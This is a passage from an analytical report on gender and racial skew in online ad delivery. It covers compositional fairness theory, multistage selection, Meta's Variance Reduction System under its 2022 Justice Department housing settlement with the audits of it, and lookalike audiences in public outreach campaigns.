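This correction works for only one advert at a time. Take the three job adverts that Sapiezynski and colleagues showed to one Special Ad Audience, which they describe as balanced by gender. The first row below gives their results. The other rows assume that exactly half of that audience were men, and show what would happen if an employer changed it to balance each advert in turn:

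| Advert the employer balances | Men in eligible audience | Men reached: AI jobs | Men reached: generic | Men reached: supermarket jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 66% | 54% | 28% |
| AI jobs | 34% | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Generic | 46% | 62% | 50% | 25% |
| Supermarket jobs | 72% | 83% | 75% | 50% |

The AI advert reached 1.94 men per woman and the supermarket advert 0.39, a ratio of about five to one. Changing the audience multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the ratio between them stays the same. No single audience can therefore balance both adverts, whatever the original audience looked like. The best compromise would leave the AI advert at 69% men and the supermarket advert at 31%.

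An advertiser using a lookalike model has a further problem, because it controls the source audience but not the eligible audience. A source with 50% men led to about 70% men among the people reached, or 2.33 men per woman. That multiplier cannot be the same for every source, because about 3% or 4% of the people reached from an all-female source were men, and a constant multiplier would give none. The college therefore could not rely on a source with 30% men to produce an even split, as a constant multiplier would predict, and would have to find the right source by trial and error.

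### Why the rates may not stay fixed

These calculations assume that delivery rates stay the same when the audience changes. But the rates result from many auctions, and several things could change them.

The people the college adds may differ from those already in the audience. Suppose it keeps its 10,000 men and adds 6,667 women, which also makes the audience 62.5% women. If it finds these women by lowering the cut-off in its lookalike model, they will resemble its past students less than the first 10,000 women do. The platform may also predict that they are less likely to click. If 2% of the added women see the advert, it reaches 733 women and 1,000 men in total, and women's share of the people reached rises from 37.5% to 42%.

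The two groups also share a budget. If the college instead removes 2,500 men, it may remove some of the cheapest openings, and the software would spend part of the money for those openings on women. Women's delivery rate would then rise, and the advert could reach more women than the college intended.

A learning system also complicates balancing because it revises its predictions as results come in. Suppose women click more often than the model predicted, and it raises its estimates until women and men see the advert at the same rate. The college's audience, made 62.5% female to correct a skew towards men, would then produce an equally large skew towards women. If the first women to see the advert happened not to click, the system could instead show it to women less often, and the feedback loop that Baumann describes could keep that rate low.

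The college could respond by checking its results every day and readjusting the audience. This might work, but the college would then be making corrections based on the outcome instead of relying on a balanced input.

### Fair systems that are unfair together

The computer scientists Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, asked whether a system is fair if all of its parts are fair. They mainly used a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For each task, such as choosing who sees a job advert, the definition assumes an agreed distance D(u, v) between any two people, from 0 if they are alike for that task to 1 if they are completely different. A system that gives them chances p(u) and p(v) is fair if:

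|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

This standard is demanding, and Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the need for an agreed distance is the main obstacle to using it. But it makes the effect of competition easy to see. In one of their examples, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for a single ad space. The figures here are invented. Robin and Sam are equally qualified for the job, but Sam is much more interested in household goods, and the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid.

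| | Robin | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the household-goods advertiser bids | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the job advertiser bids | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of seeing the job advert | 40% | 10% |

The job advertiser is fair because it gives two equally qualified people the same chance. The household-goods advertiser is also fair if the distance between Robin and Sam for its task is at least 0.6. But Robin is four times as likely as Sam to see the job advert.

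Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any two tasks and any rule for choosing between competing adverts, there are systems that are fair separately but unfair when combined. The only condition is that neither task has a trivial distance, meaning one that treats every pair of people as either identical or completely different. The theorem does not show that every combination is unfair, but Dwork and Ilvento expected the problem to be common in practice and cited Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advert as evidence.

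They found similar problems with group fairness, which they define as giving equally qualified members of different groups the same average chance of seeing an advert. Suppose a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser each give women and men equal chances within each level of qualification or interest. If more women than men are interested in household goods, competition from the household-goods advert will still skew the job advert towards men.

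A person must pass both the targeting and delivery selections to see an advert. If the selections are independent, the chances multiply. Someone with a 90% chance at each stage has an 81% chance overall, while someone with a 50% chance at each has a 25% chance overall. A gap of 40 percentage points at each stage becomes a gap of 56 points overall.

Treating everyone identically at each stage can also produce an unfair result overall. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay the fees, five need a quarter of the cost and three need all of it. The financial aid office has limited money, so it offers each student full aid with the same probability. The two who can pay will attend anyway, but the three with no money can attend only if they are offered aid.

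A group's delivery rate depends on the population in which it is measured. Suppose the college's model selects 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the platform predicts that 50 women and 50 men from the same population would click. If only 10 women but 40 men are both selected and predicted to click, an advert shown to all of them reaches an audience that is 80% men. The platform could still correctly report that it predicted clicks at the same rate for women and men across the whole population. In the share formula, w(g) therefore has to be the rate within the eligible audience, which can differ greatly between groups even when the rates across the whole population are equal.

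### Multiplying scores

In *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019), Wang, Thain and colleagues found the same problem in recommendation systems, which often multiply the outputs of several models. In their example, a system ranks four books by predicted click rate times predicted rating. The ranking counts as fair if books by white and non-white authors get equally prominent places.

| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
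|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the books are ranked by either prediction alone, non-white authors' books come first and last, with the white authors' books in between. Multiplying the two predictions puts both white authors' books at the top, because they do moderately well on both, while each non-white author's book does very well on one and badly on the other.

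An advert auction also multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate. Even if bids and estimates were each balanced between women and men, their products might not be.

Wang and colleagues also proved that fairness does carry over under certain conditions, for instance if both groups have the same median score on each model and the logarithms of the scores, and the sums of those logarithms, are symmetrically distributed. In tests on several datasets and a large real-world recommendation system, making each model fairer separately removed most of the whole system's unfairness, but improving any one model alone was not enough.

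This is encouraging for a company that controls every model. The college controls only the first stage, so its position is closer to that of someone who can improve only one model. The job adverts above show that the failure happens in practice.

### Selection in several stages

A person's outcome at the second stage can also depend on who else passed the first. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that hires teams and later promotes the best performer on each. The company could hire fairly but place almost every minority candidate on a team with a more qualified majority candidate. The promotion rule would treat everyone on a team fairly, yet minority candidates would rarely be promoted. The company might do this with good intentions, such as giving minority employees a mentor.

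The paper proves that the resulting unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that checking each stage separately can miss it. A person's chance of seeing an advert similarly depends on who else is in the eligible audience, because they all compete for the same budget. Adding people who are cheap to reach can reduce Sam's chance of seeing the advert even if nothing about Sam has changed.

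Dwork and colleagues conclude that the designs of the two stages must depend on each other. The designers of the first stage need to know what the second is allowed to do, though not exactly what it will do. They can then select people in a way that works for every permitted second stage. For the college, this would mean getting Meta to commit to a limit on how differently its delivery system may treat similar people. A promise to use the best available prediction would not be enough, because it does not limit that difference.

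In hiring, too, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) finds that selecting women and men equally for a shortlist does not guarantee diversity after the employer's final decision. One possible reason is that both stages use similar criteria. If a quota adds women who scored slightly lower at the first stage, the employer will tend to reject those same women. The paper proposes making the algorithm's criteria less similar to the employer's. Lookalike models and delivery systems could have this problem too, since both select people who are likely to respond.

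An auditor can find where a gap arises by measuring each stage separately and then combining the results. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) does this for a simulated hiring process in which AI agents act as two committees. It measures the gap between groups in passing the first committee, then the gap in success with the second among candidates who passed the first. These two measures correspond to the college's e(g) and w(g).

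Checking whether balance at one stage carries to the next requires data from both. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, divides the agency's hiring process into seven stages. The agency can compare how often it shortlists women and men, but employers make the final choice and do not report the outcome. The agency therefore cannot tell whether a balanced shortlist leads to balanced hiring. The audit also found that people aged 55 and over were missing from the process entirely, which a comparison of shortlisting rates for women and men could not have shown.

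The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that an analysis of bias must cover the whole system, including the people and procedures around the algorithms. There is little general theory for such an analysis. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says it is "little-understood" how fairness guarantees combine across several AI systems, although researchers have studied the equivalent question for privacy in detail.

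### When balance does carry over

The formula shows what a guarantee needs. Either the delivery rates must be equal, or something must fix the result regardless of the rates.

Random delivery makes the rates equal on average. If the platform chose 1,600 people at random from an eligible audience that was half women, women would make up about 47.5% to 52.5% of those chosen 95% of the time. The platform would have to choose people at random, not openings for an advert. If women used Facebook more and created 60% of the openings, choosing openings at random would give women about 60% of the impressions. Showing the advert to everyone in the eligible audience would also make the rates equal, at 100%.

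Dwork and Ilvento propose a partial version of random delivery for competing advertisers. The platform first picks one advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for every user, then lets that advertiser decide whether to show its advert. In the household-goods example, if each advertiser has a 50% chance of being picked, Robin and Sam both see the job advert 25% of the time. This preserves whatever fairness each advertiser had. However, more spaces stay empty. Robin sees one of the two adverts 35% of the time instead of 60%, and Sam 65% instead of 90%.

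Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, 2019) designed auctions that add no unfairness of their own among advertisers of the same kind, as long as each advertiser bids similarly for similar people. The platform does not need to know which people are similar, because it can rely on the bids. Under automatic bidding, however, Meta sets the bids, so the college could not ensure by itself that similar people receive similar bids.

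A binding constraint on the output, unlike balance at an earlier stage, limits how skewed the final audience can be. Suppose the platform must keep women between 45% and 55% of the people reached, redirecting or stopping delivery if necessary. The final audience will then be balanced to within five points even if the eligible audience is not, as long as the eligible audience contains enough women and men. To guarantee this, the constraint must apply to every advert and to the quantity that matters. Meta's settlement over housing adverts falls short because it limits impressions rather than reach and requires only a certain percentage of adverts to stay within the limits, as Imana and colleagues explain.

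Delivery quotas set in advance how many people in each group will see the advert. If the college could require 800 women and 800 men, the platform would stop showing the advert to each group once it had reached 800 people. Dwork and Ilvento proved that a quota can meet a demographic target whatever order people arrive in. Separate budgets for each group, which Corpus and Koenecke studied, are less exact because they fix only spending.

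A quota does not control whom the platform chooses within each group. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, the most qualified men and the least qualified women arrive first, so a system that fills its quotas in order of arrival selects those people. The selection is balanced by gender, but it could mislead a later employer into thinking women are less qualified.

Quotas can also give individual men and women very unequal chances of seeing an advert. If 1,000 women and 5,000 men are eligible and the advert must reach 1,000 of each, every woman sees it but only one man in five does. A quota can give both groups equal numbers and equal chances only if the eligible audience contains as many women as men. Balancing the first stage is therefore useful, even though it doesn't guarantee balanced delivery by itself.

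Another option is to require equal rates at every stage, measured among the people who reached that stage. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) compares this with requiring fairness only in the final selection. Requiring fairness at every stage can make the selection less accurate, because an imbalance at one stage cannot be offset at another. In the paper's experiments, this loss could often be kept small.

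Even equal rates within each campaign may not produce equal rates overall. Suppose the college runs two campaigns:

| Campaign | Eligible women | Eligible men | Rate for both | Women reached | Men reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 180 | 20 |
| Large budget | 1,000 | 9,000 | 20% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | | 380 | 1,820 |

Women and men had the same chance of being reached in each campaign, but overall the adverts reached 3.8% of the women and 18.2% of the men. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that the combined gap can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points even if no single period has a gap.

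### Combinations of gender and race

A guarantee also covers only the groups it names. Suppose the college has an eligible audience with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and its advert reaches these 1,000 people:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| White | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Exactly half of the people reached are women and exactly half are Black, but only 5% are Black women, compared with 25% of the eligible audience. The advert could have reached no Black women and produced the same totals. Meta's settlement has this gap because it measures gender and race separately. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) shows the equivalent for individual fairness: a system can ignore each of two attributes separately and still treat people differently because of the combination.

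A quota for each of the four groups would solve this problem, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two genders, four racial categories and six age bands make 48 combinations, so an advert that reached 1,000 people would reach an average of only about 21 in each.

Advertisers also cannot identify some groups. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, sellers of household goods bid heavily for new mothers. A job advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for all women. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible, 400 of the women are new mothers, and the advert reaches 100 men. The higher bids could raise the number of women reached to 100, but if the household-goods sellers still outbid the job advertiser for every new mother, all 100 will come from the other 600 women, and the advert will be balanced by gender but reach no new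 mothers.

The job advertiser may be unable to detect this, since the law may forbid it from collecting data on who is a parent. A quota for women would not help, because the platform could fill it with the same 100 women. On average, random delivery would reach new mothers in proportion to their share of the eligible audience, without anyone having to identify them.

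## Correcting skew inside the platform's auction

A platform can correct skew during delivery, where the advertiser has little control. VRS does this by measuring who has seen an advert so far and adjusting the advert's chances of winning later auctions. Meta built VRS to settle a lawsuit, and the settlement determines what it must balance.

### The 2022 settlement

On 21 June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed a settlement the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the lawsuit challenged three parts of Meta's advertising system: targeting options that let advertisers exclude protected groups, the lookalike and Special Ad Audience tools, and delivery algorithms that allegedly relied in part on characteristics such as race and sex. This was the department's first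 challenge to algorithmic bias under the Act.

On 27 June, a court approved the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta. In it, Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of 115,054 dollars, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts and to build a system that would bring an advert's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The two sides still had to agree on how much closer. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the department could have gone back to court.

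Meta and the US Department of Justice reached agreement in January 2023, and Meta launched its Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing adverts on 9 January. It planned to add credit and employment adverts later that year, according to *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023), an article from NAR, the American estate agents' association.

The lawsuit concerned race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the settlement requires VRS to correct only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity. An advert for a flat could therefore reach very few parents or disabled people without affecting Meta's compliance.

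### How VRS adjusts delivery

VRS does not cover the college's evening course. But suppose the college also owns some flats and advertises them for rent. Meta described in 2023 how the system would handle such an advert:

1. Before launch, Meta trains a controller in a simulation of its auctions. The controller tries different adjustments and learns which ones bring audiences closer to the target.
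2. The college's advert starts running without any adjustment until it has received a fixed number of impressions, called k.
3. Meta counts those impressions by age, gender and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy.
4. Meta compares the noisy counts with the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many adverts people have recently received.
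5. The controller chooses a strategy for the next k impressions. In each auction, it decides whether to boost the advert's bid.
6. Meta measures again after every k impressions until the campaign ends.

Suppose Robin and Sam are both eligible to see the advert for the flats, and the figures are the same as for the programming course. For Sam, the advert has a total value of 3 cents and loses to the advert for running shoes, which has a total value of 5 cents. If the controller multiplies the bid for the flats by 2.5, the first part of that advert's total value rises from 2 cents to 5. Adding 1 cent for ad quality brings the total to 6 cents, so Sam sees the advert for the flats.

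Imana and colleagues describe the controller as adjusting bids up or down. Meta's paper describes it as either applying a boost or not. This can also reduce delivery to a group, because an advert without a boost may lose to others and because both groups share a budget.

The controller receives a numerical summary of the content and adverts that Sam has interacted with, but not Sam's gender or race. It uses this summary to predict whether showing Sam the advert would improve the balance. VRS depends on these summaries correlating with demographics, which Meta acknowledges is likely. Data about users' behaviour allowed Special Ad Audiences to reproduce a gender skew without using gender, and such data can also help a controller reduce a skew.

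The controller's goals may conflict. If an advert has reached too few women but too many Black people, showing it to a Black woman would improve the gender balance and worsen the racial one. Meta designed the system not to favour either goal consistently, and it cannot always achieve both.

Small campaigns are also harder to correct. With a k of 15, the example Meta gives, an advert with 15,000 impressions would get 1,000 rounds of measurement, but one with 150 would get only 10. Each measurement would also be imprecise because 15 impressions are a very small sample. If women made up half of the underlying audience, their share of any 15 impressions would typically differ from 50% by about 13 percentage points through chance alone, even before Meta added noise. A larger k would make each measurement more reliable but leave fewer chances to respond.

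### The variance formula

The settlement uses "variance" for the difference between the eligible ratio and the delivery ratio, which is each group's share of the advert's impressions. This is not the usual statistical meaning of the word. The formula adds up the differences for all groups and halves the total:

variance = ½ × sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| over every group

If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women, and men receive 0.4 of the advert's impressions and women 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. A tenth of the impressions would therefore have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice.

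Race has four categories in this calculation. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| White | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, 11%. If the advert had 2,000 impressions, 220 of them would have to go to different groups.

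The formula can hide the exclusion of a small group. Suppose Black people make up 8% of the eligible ratio, but the advert reaches none of them and their share of impressions goes to white people. The variance is only 8%, which is within the settlement's 10% limit.

### Targets and official review

The settlement sets coverage targets, which are the percentages of housing adverts that must have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%, so individual adverts can exceed these limits. The targets rose in three stages during 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court. Meta had to report its results every four months to an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse.

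The table shows the first and last stages for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. The results come from Guidehouse's first report and its third, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | First target (April 2023) | First result | Final target (December 2023) | Result, September to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
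| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Under the final targets, 190 of every 1,000 such adverts could exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount. The targets are slightly lower for all adverts with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too.

Guidehouse calculated the same coverage as Meta in every category and tested Meta's methods on artificial data. The matching results confirm Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each advert. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse did not run test adverts, receive information about costs or have direct access to Meta's internal data, so it had limited means of checking those totals. Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent.

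The review found a fault in Meta's sampling. Meta estimates the eligible ratio from up to 6,000 people per advert, but its software often returned fewer than requested. Only 73.2% of the samples Meta checked from late 2023 were complete. Guidehouse estimated how much the smallest samples could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would still have met every target, though by only 1.2 percentage points in the closest case. Guidehouse considered 385 people enough for a sample, and over 99.7% of samples were at least that large. But a random sample of 385 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is as large as the stricter variance limit.

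Meeting a target also does not show how much VRS contributed, because some adverts would have been within the limits anyway. Measuring its contribution requires comparing the same advert with and without VRS.

### The same advert with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues made this comparison in 36 pairs of adverts. VRS starts automatically when an advertiser declares an advert as housing, so the researchers declared one copy in each pair as housing and left the other undeclared. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than real housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing adverts.

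They tested each of the six adverts for gender and for race, and repeated each test with three audiences. Every advert ran for 24 hours with a budget of 20 dollars and received at least 1,100 impressions.

| | Pairs | Without VRS | With VRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 18 | Variance above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Gender | 18 | Variance below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some cases |

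The result for race is strong. The gender tests show less because most of the adverts were already well within the limit, so VRS had little to correct.

The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Other advertisers could have competed harder for one audience than for the other, but this is unlikely to explain why race variance fell below 10% in all 18 pairs.

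Declaring an advert as housing may do more than apply VRS to it. Meta said in 2023 that it was removing features related to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit adverts, which could explain part of the improvement. However, when the researchers declared the hair-product advert as employment and as credit, which should have triggered the same removal, its audience changed much less. Removing those features alone therefore probably does not explain the improvement for housing.

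### How much depends on the baseline

The researchers estimated the eligible ratios by averaging the results from the adverts that ran with VRS, which biases the comparison towards finding that VRS works. If VRS had consistently delivered adverts to the wrong mix of people, the estimate would have been wrong too, and the adverts would still have appeared close to it.

The hair-product advert shows how much the baseline matters. The table compares its results with the estimated baseline of 42% Black and with the even split in the researchers' original lists.

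| How the advert ran | Black share of impressions | Distance from 42% | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared, no VRS | 60–65% | 18–23 points | 10–15 points |
| Declared as employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points | 5–10 points |
| Declared as housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points | 6–7 points |

VRS improved the balance of housing adverts against either baseline, but by much less against 50% than against 42%. The conclusion about employment and credit adverts depends more on the baseline. They stayed above the 10% limit and close to uncorrected delivery when measured against 42%, as Imana and colleagues concluded, but did about as well as the housing adverts when measured against 50%.

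The lower baseline is more plausible because the researchers' separate check of matched accounts gave almost the same figure without using VRS. However, that check counted accounts, not the adverts each person had recently received.

Meta may well correct employment and credit adverts less strictly, because it extended VRS to them voluntarily and the settlement's targets apply only to housing. Meta had said that all three used the same framework, but Imana and colleagues recommend that it also publish its targets for employment and credit. They tested only one advert in these categories, so other adverts might have shown a larger improvement.

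### Impressions instead of people

The advert for the flats could get a perfect score even if it reached unequal numbers of women and men. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible ratio is even, the variance is zero, although the advert reached 100 times as many men as women.

They recommend measuring variance in reach instead, which would remove any incentive to balance an advert by showing it repeatedly to the same few people. Their tests did not show that Meta was doing this deliberately, but the compliance targets do not prevent it.

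### Exempting the largest adverts

An advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets with small adverts and let the largest ones exceed the limits.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political adverts that ran on Meta in the US in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions in total. They used political adverts because Meta publishes their size, and assumed that housing adverts vary in size in a similar way. A few very large adverts accounted for most of the impressions:

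| Adverts allowed to exceed the limit | Share of impressions if Meta exempts the largest | Share if the exempt adverts are random |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (10% limit for race) | 78.9% | 19% |
| 39% (5% limit for race) | 90.3% | 39% |

These figures describe what the terms allow, not what Meta did. The available evidence weakly suggests that larger adverts met the limits more often. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, VRS operates on all housing adverts. Meta expected it to work better on large adverts because they allow more rounds of correction. In late 2023, 82.3% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, compared with 81.3% of all adverts with at least 300. But these categories are too broad to show what happened to adverts with millions of impressions.

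The researchers suggest setting separate coverage targets for adverts of different sizes and asking the reviewer to compare the adverts that meet the limits with those that do not.

### Levelling down

VRS could also reduce variance by levelling down, which means showing an advert to fewer people in the better-served group without showing it to anyone new. Upturn, an American non-profit, makes the same criticism of the compliance targets in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025).

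The invented prices from the earlier example of competition show how different these corrections can be. Women's cheapest 10,000 openings cost one cent each and the next 20,000 cost two cents, while men's cheapest 30,000 all cost one cent. Suppose the college spends 400 dollars on its flats and the eligible ratio is even:

| Outcome | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
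| No correction | 10,000 | 30,000 | 400 dollars |
| Even split, same budget | 16,667 | 16,667 | 400 dollars |
| Even split, same total impressions | 20,000 | 20,000 | 500 dollars |
| Levelling up | 30,000 | 30,000 | 800 dollars |
| Levelling down | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 dollars |

All four corrections have zero variance, so they score equally under the settlement's formula, even though levelling down leaves women no better off than no correction would.

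Imana and colleagues found some evidence of levelling down. They looked closely at six pairs of hair-product adverts, which without VRS tended to reach more women and more Black people. In four of the six, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups they compared. In a fifth, one group lost substantial exposure and the other did not gain a similar amount.

Across all 36 pairs, mean reach fell by 9.82% with VRS, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02%. The two changes are closely related, because if 20 dollars reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, each person costs about 11% more. A boost can raise costs by helping an advert win auctions it would otherwise have lost, which tend to have stronger competition. Meta had noted that a boost does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on competing adverts.

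A fall in total reach does not by itself prove levelling down. In the second row of the table, total impressions fall by 17% but women still gain 6,667 impressions. The breakdown by group is stronger evidence than the average, although it comes from a single advert. The loss also depends on how the skew is corrected, since the researchers reached more people for the same money by giving each group a separate budget.

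### Who pays for the correction

If women cost more to reach and the college wants to keep the same total number of impressions, someone has to cover the extra cost, which is 100 dollars in the table. The college could pay it, Meta could absorb it by charging less for the corrected impressions, or they could share it. If neither pays, the total number of impressions has to fall.

Imana and colleagues report that, in simulations by Baumann and colleagues, fairness rules for ad delivery could lead to levelling down unless platforms explicitly shared the cost or the rules also prevented the total number of impressions from falling.

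Their example of click probabilities helps explain why. A click earned the platform 0.2, and the alternative advert was worth 0.1 for a woman and 0.03 for a man, so the click probability needed to justify showing the advert was 50% for women and 15% for men. If a rule required the platform to reach equal shares of both groups, and click probabilities had the same distribution in each, it would need the same threshold for both.

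The common threshold that reduces the platform's profit least is 32.5%. At that point, the platform loses 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.035 by showing the advert to one more woman, the same amount it gains by showing it to one more man. Men with click probabilities between 15% and 32.5% would no longer see the advert, while women with click probabilities between 32.5% and 50% would start to see it. If low click probabilities are more common than high ones, more men lose the advert than women gain it, so fewer people see it overall. A rule that prevented this fall would lower the threshold and reduce the platform's profit further.

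Celis and colleagues proposed adding fairness constraints to the auction itself, so that adverts get balanced exposure across demographic groups. Nasr and Tschantz proposed keeping the auction's rules and changing the advertisers' bids. VRS is closer to the second approach because it changes a bid and lets the auction run as usual, but Meta, rather than the advertiser, makes the change.

A constraint can be looser than an exact match. If the auction had to give women at least 45% of the impressions for the flats, 400 dollars would buy about 15,500 for women and 19,000 for men. That is about 1,150 more impressions in total than an even split would give, but about 1,150 fewer for women.

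The college would find it difficult to adjust bids by gender on its own, because it would need to bid separately for women and men, and Meta does not let US housing advertisers target by gender. Meta can make the adjustment because it controls the auction and has the data. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta either guarantee that VRS will not reduce an advert's impressions, or change its pricing to share the cost with advertisers. They also cite research by Peysakhovich and others showing that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part, which is a risk if advertisers have to pay the whole cost.

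### Meta's case for its design

Meta argues that it should correct the outcome because it often cannot identify the cause. A skew might come from competition, a sudden rise in traffic, chance or differences in behaviour, and VRS responds to all of them in the same way. This is an advantage because removing gender from a prediction model would not help if the skew came from the price of reaching women.

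Meta also argues that accurate predictions can reproduce historical injustice. If women have had fewer role models in physics, they may click less often on adverts for physics careers, and a model that predicts this correctly will show them fewer of those adverts. Correcting the skew in the audience could solve this problem, but better predictions would not.

Meta argues that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because housing advertisers can no longer target by age, gender or zip code. It acknowledges that this baseline ignores real differences in interest. Showing people more adverts for one kind of opportunity could displace adverts for another that they would value more. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people switch off personalisation for housing, job and credit adverts, which would reduce the platform's reliance on predictions of what they want.

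Meta adds noise and hides each person's gender and race from the controller to protect privacy. It accepts that this may make VRS slightly less effective. In Guidehouse's review, Meta provided evidence that the noise increased measured variance on average, so the noise probably did not help Meta meet its targets.

Imana and colleagues question how much this protects privacy. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes with a published method, so anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make a similar estimate. The noise also makes the system harder to audit, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it. Meta has not published the value of k or the strength of the privacy protection, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a discrepancy the noise could explain.

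Meta warns that advertisers may move to platforms without similar safeguards if Meta alone restricts them. The higher costs in the 2025 tests make this more plausible, but they also strengthen the case for Meta to pay part of them.

### Does VRS still run?

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The settlement's requirements, including VRS, the coverage targets and the outside review, applied only during its term, and the court could enforce them only during that time. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta has since been free under the settlement to change VRS or switch it off. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing adverts.

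There appears to be no public confirmation that Meta still runs VRS, or of any targets it now uses. The Justice Department last updated its web page on the case in January 2025. In the latest review listed there, the fifth report, Guidehouse verified that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024.

Researchers could check whether Meta still uses VRS by repeating the paired tests, which require only an ordinary advertising account. If declaring an advert as housing no longer changes its audience, Meta has probably switched VRS off or weakened it. If the audience still changes, the tests could measure the change but could not establish whether Meta is still aiming for the 2023 targets.

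## Correcting skew from the advertiser's side in public outreach

VRS works only on Meta's platforms, and advertisers cannot choose the demographic mix it aims for. A city that wants its voters to match its adult population, or a university that wants as many men as women in a health survey, therefore has to correct any skew itself. Such advertisers often want a balanced audience even if they get fewer responses for the same money. They can also target by demographics more freely than employers or landlords can, because the platforms' bans on such targeting mainly concern jobs, housing and credit.

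A sponsor can try to balance the model that selects its eligible audience, or it can control how much it spends on each group.

### Lookalike models in outreach

Balancing a lookalike model would be the simpler option, since the sponsor would need only one campaign. But no published outreach study appears to have balanced such a model by demographic group and then measured who saw the advert. The closest evidence is still the search-engine advert that Sapiezynski and colleagues ran, where the source audience was 50% men but about 70% of the people reached were men.

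*Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* describes adverts for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina. In Durham, the researchers wanted to reach African Americans who had not registered to vote, so they built a lookalike audience from a list of African American voters. African Americans cast 21% of the votes that came through this campaign, although they made up 37% of the population. The sample was small, with a 95% interval from 8% to 39%, so the true share could have been close to 37%.

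In Greensboro, the researchers compared sources made up entirely of women or entirely of men:

| Source audience | Men's share of spending | Men's share of impressions | Men's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 54% | 56% | 66% |
| All men | 56% | 53% | 59% |

Replacing every woman in the source with a man made so little difference that an advertiser could not have corrected this audience by balancing its source. This may be because the cut-off was wide. Facebook selected the top 10% of users nationally and then kept those who lived in Greensboro, whereas Sapiezynski and colleagues used the top 1%.

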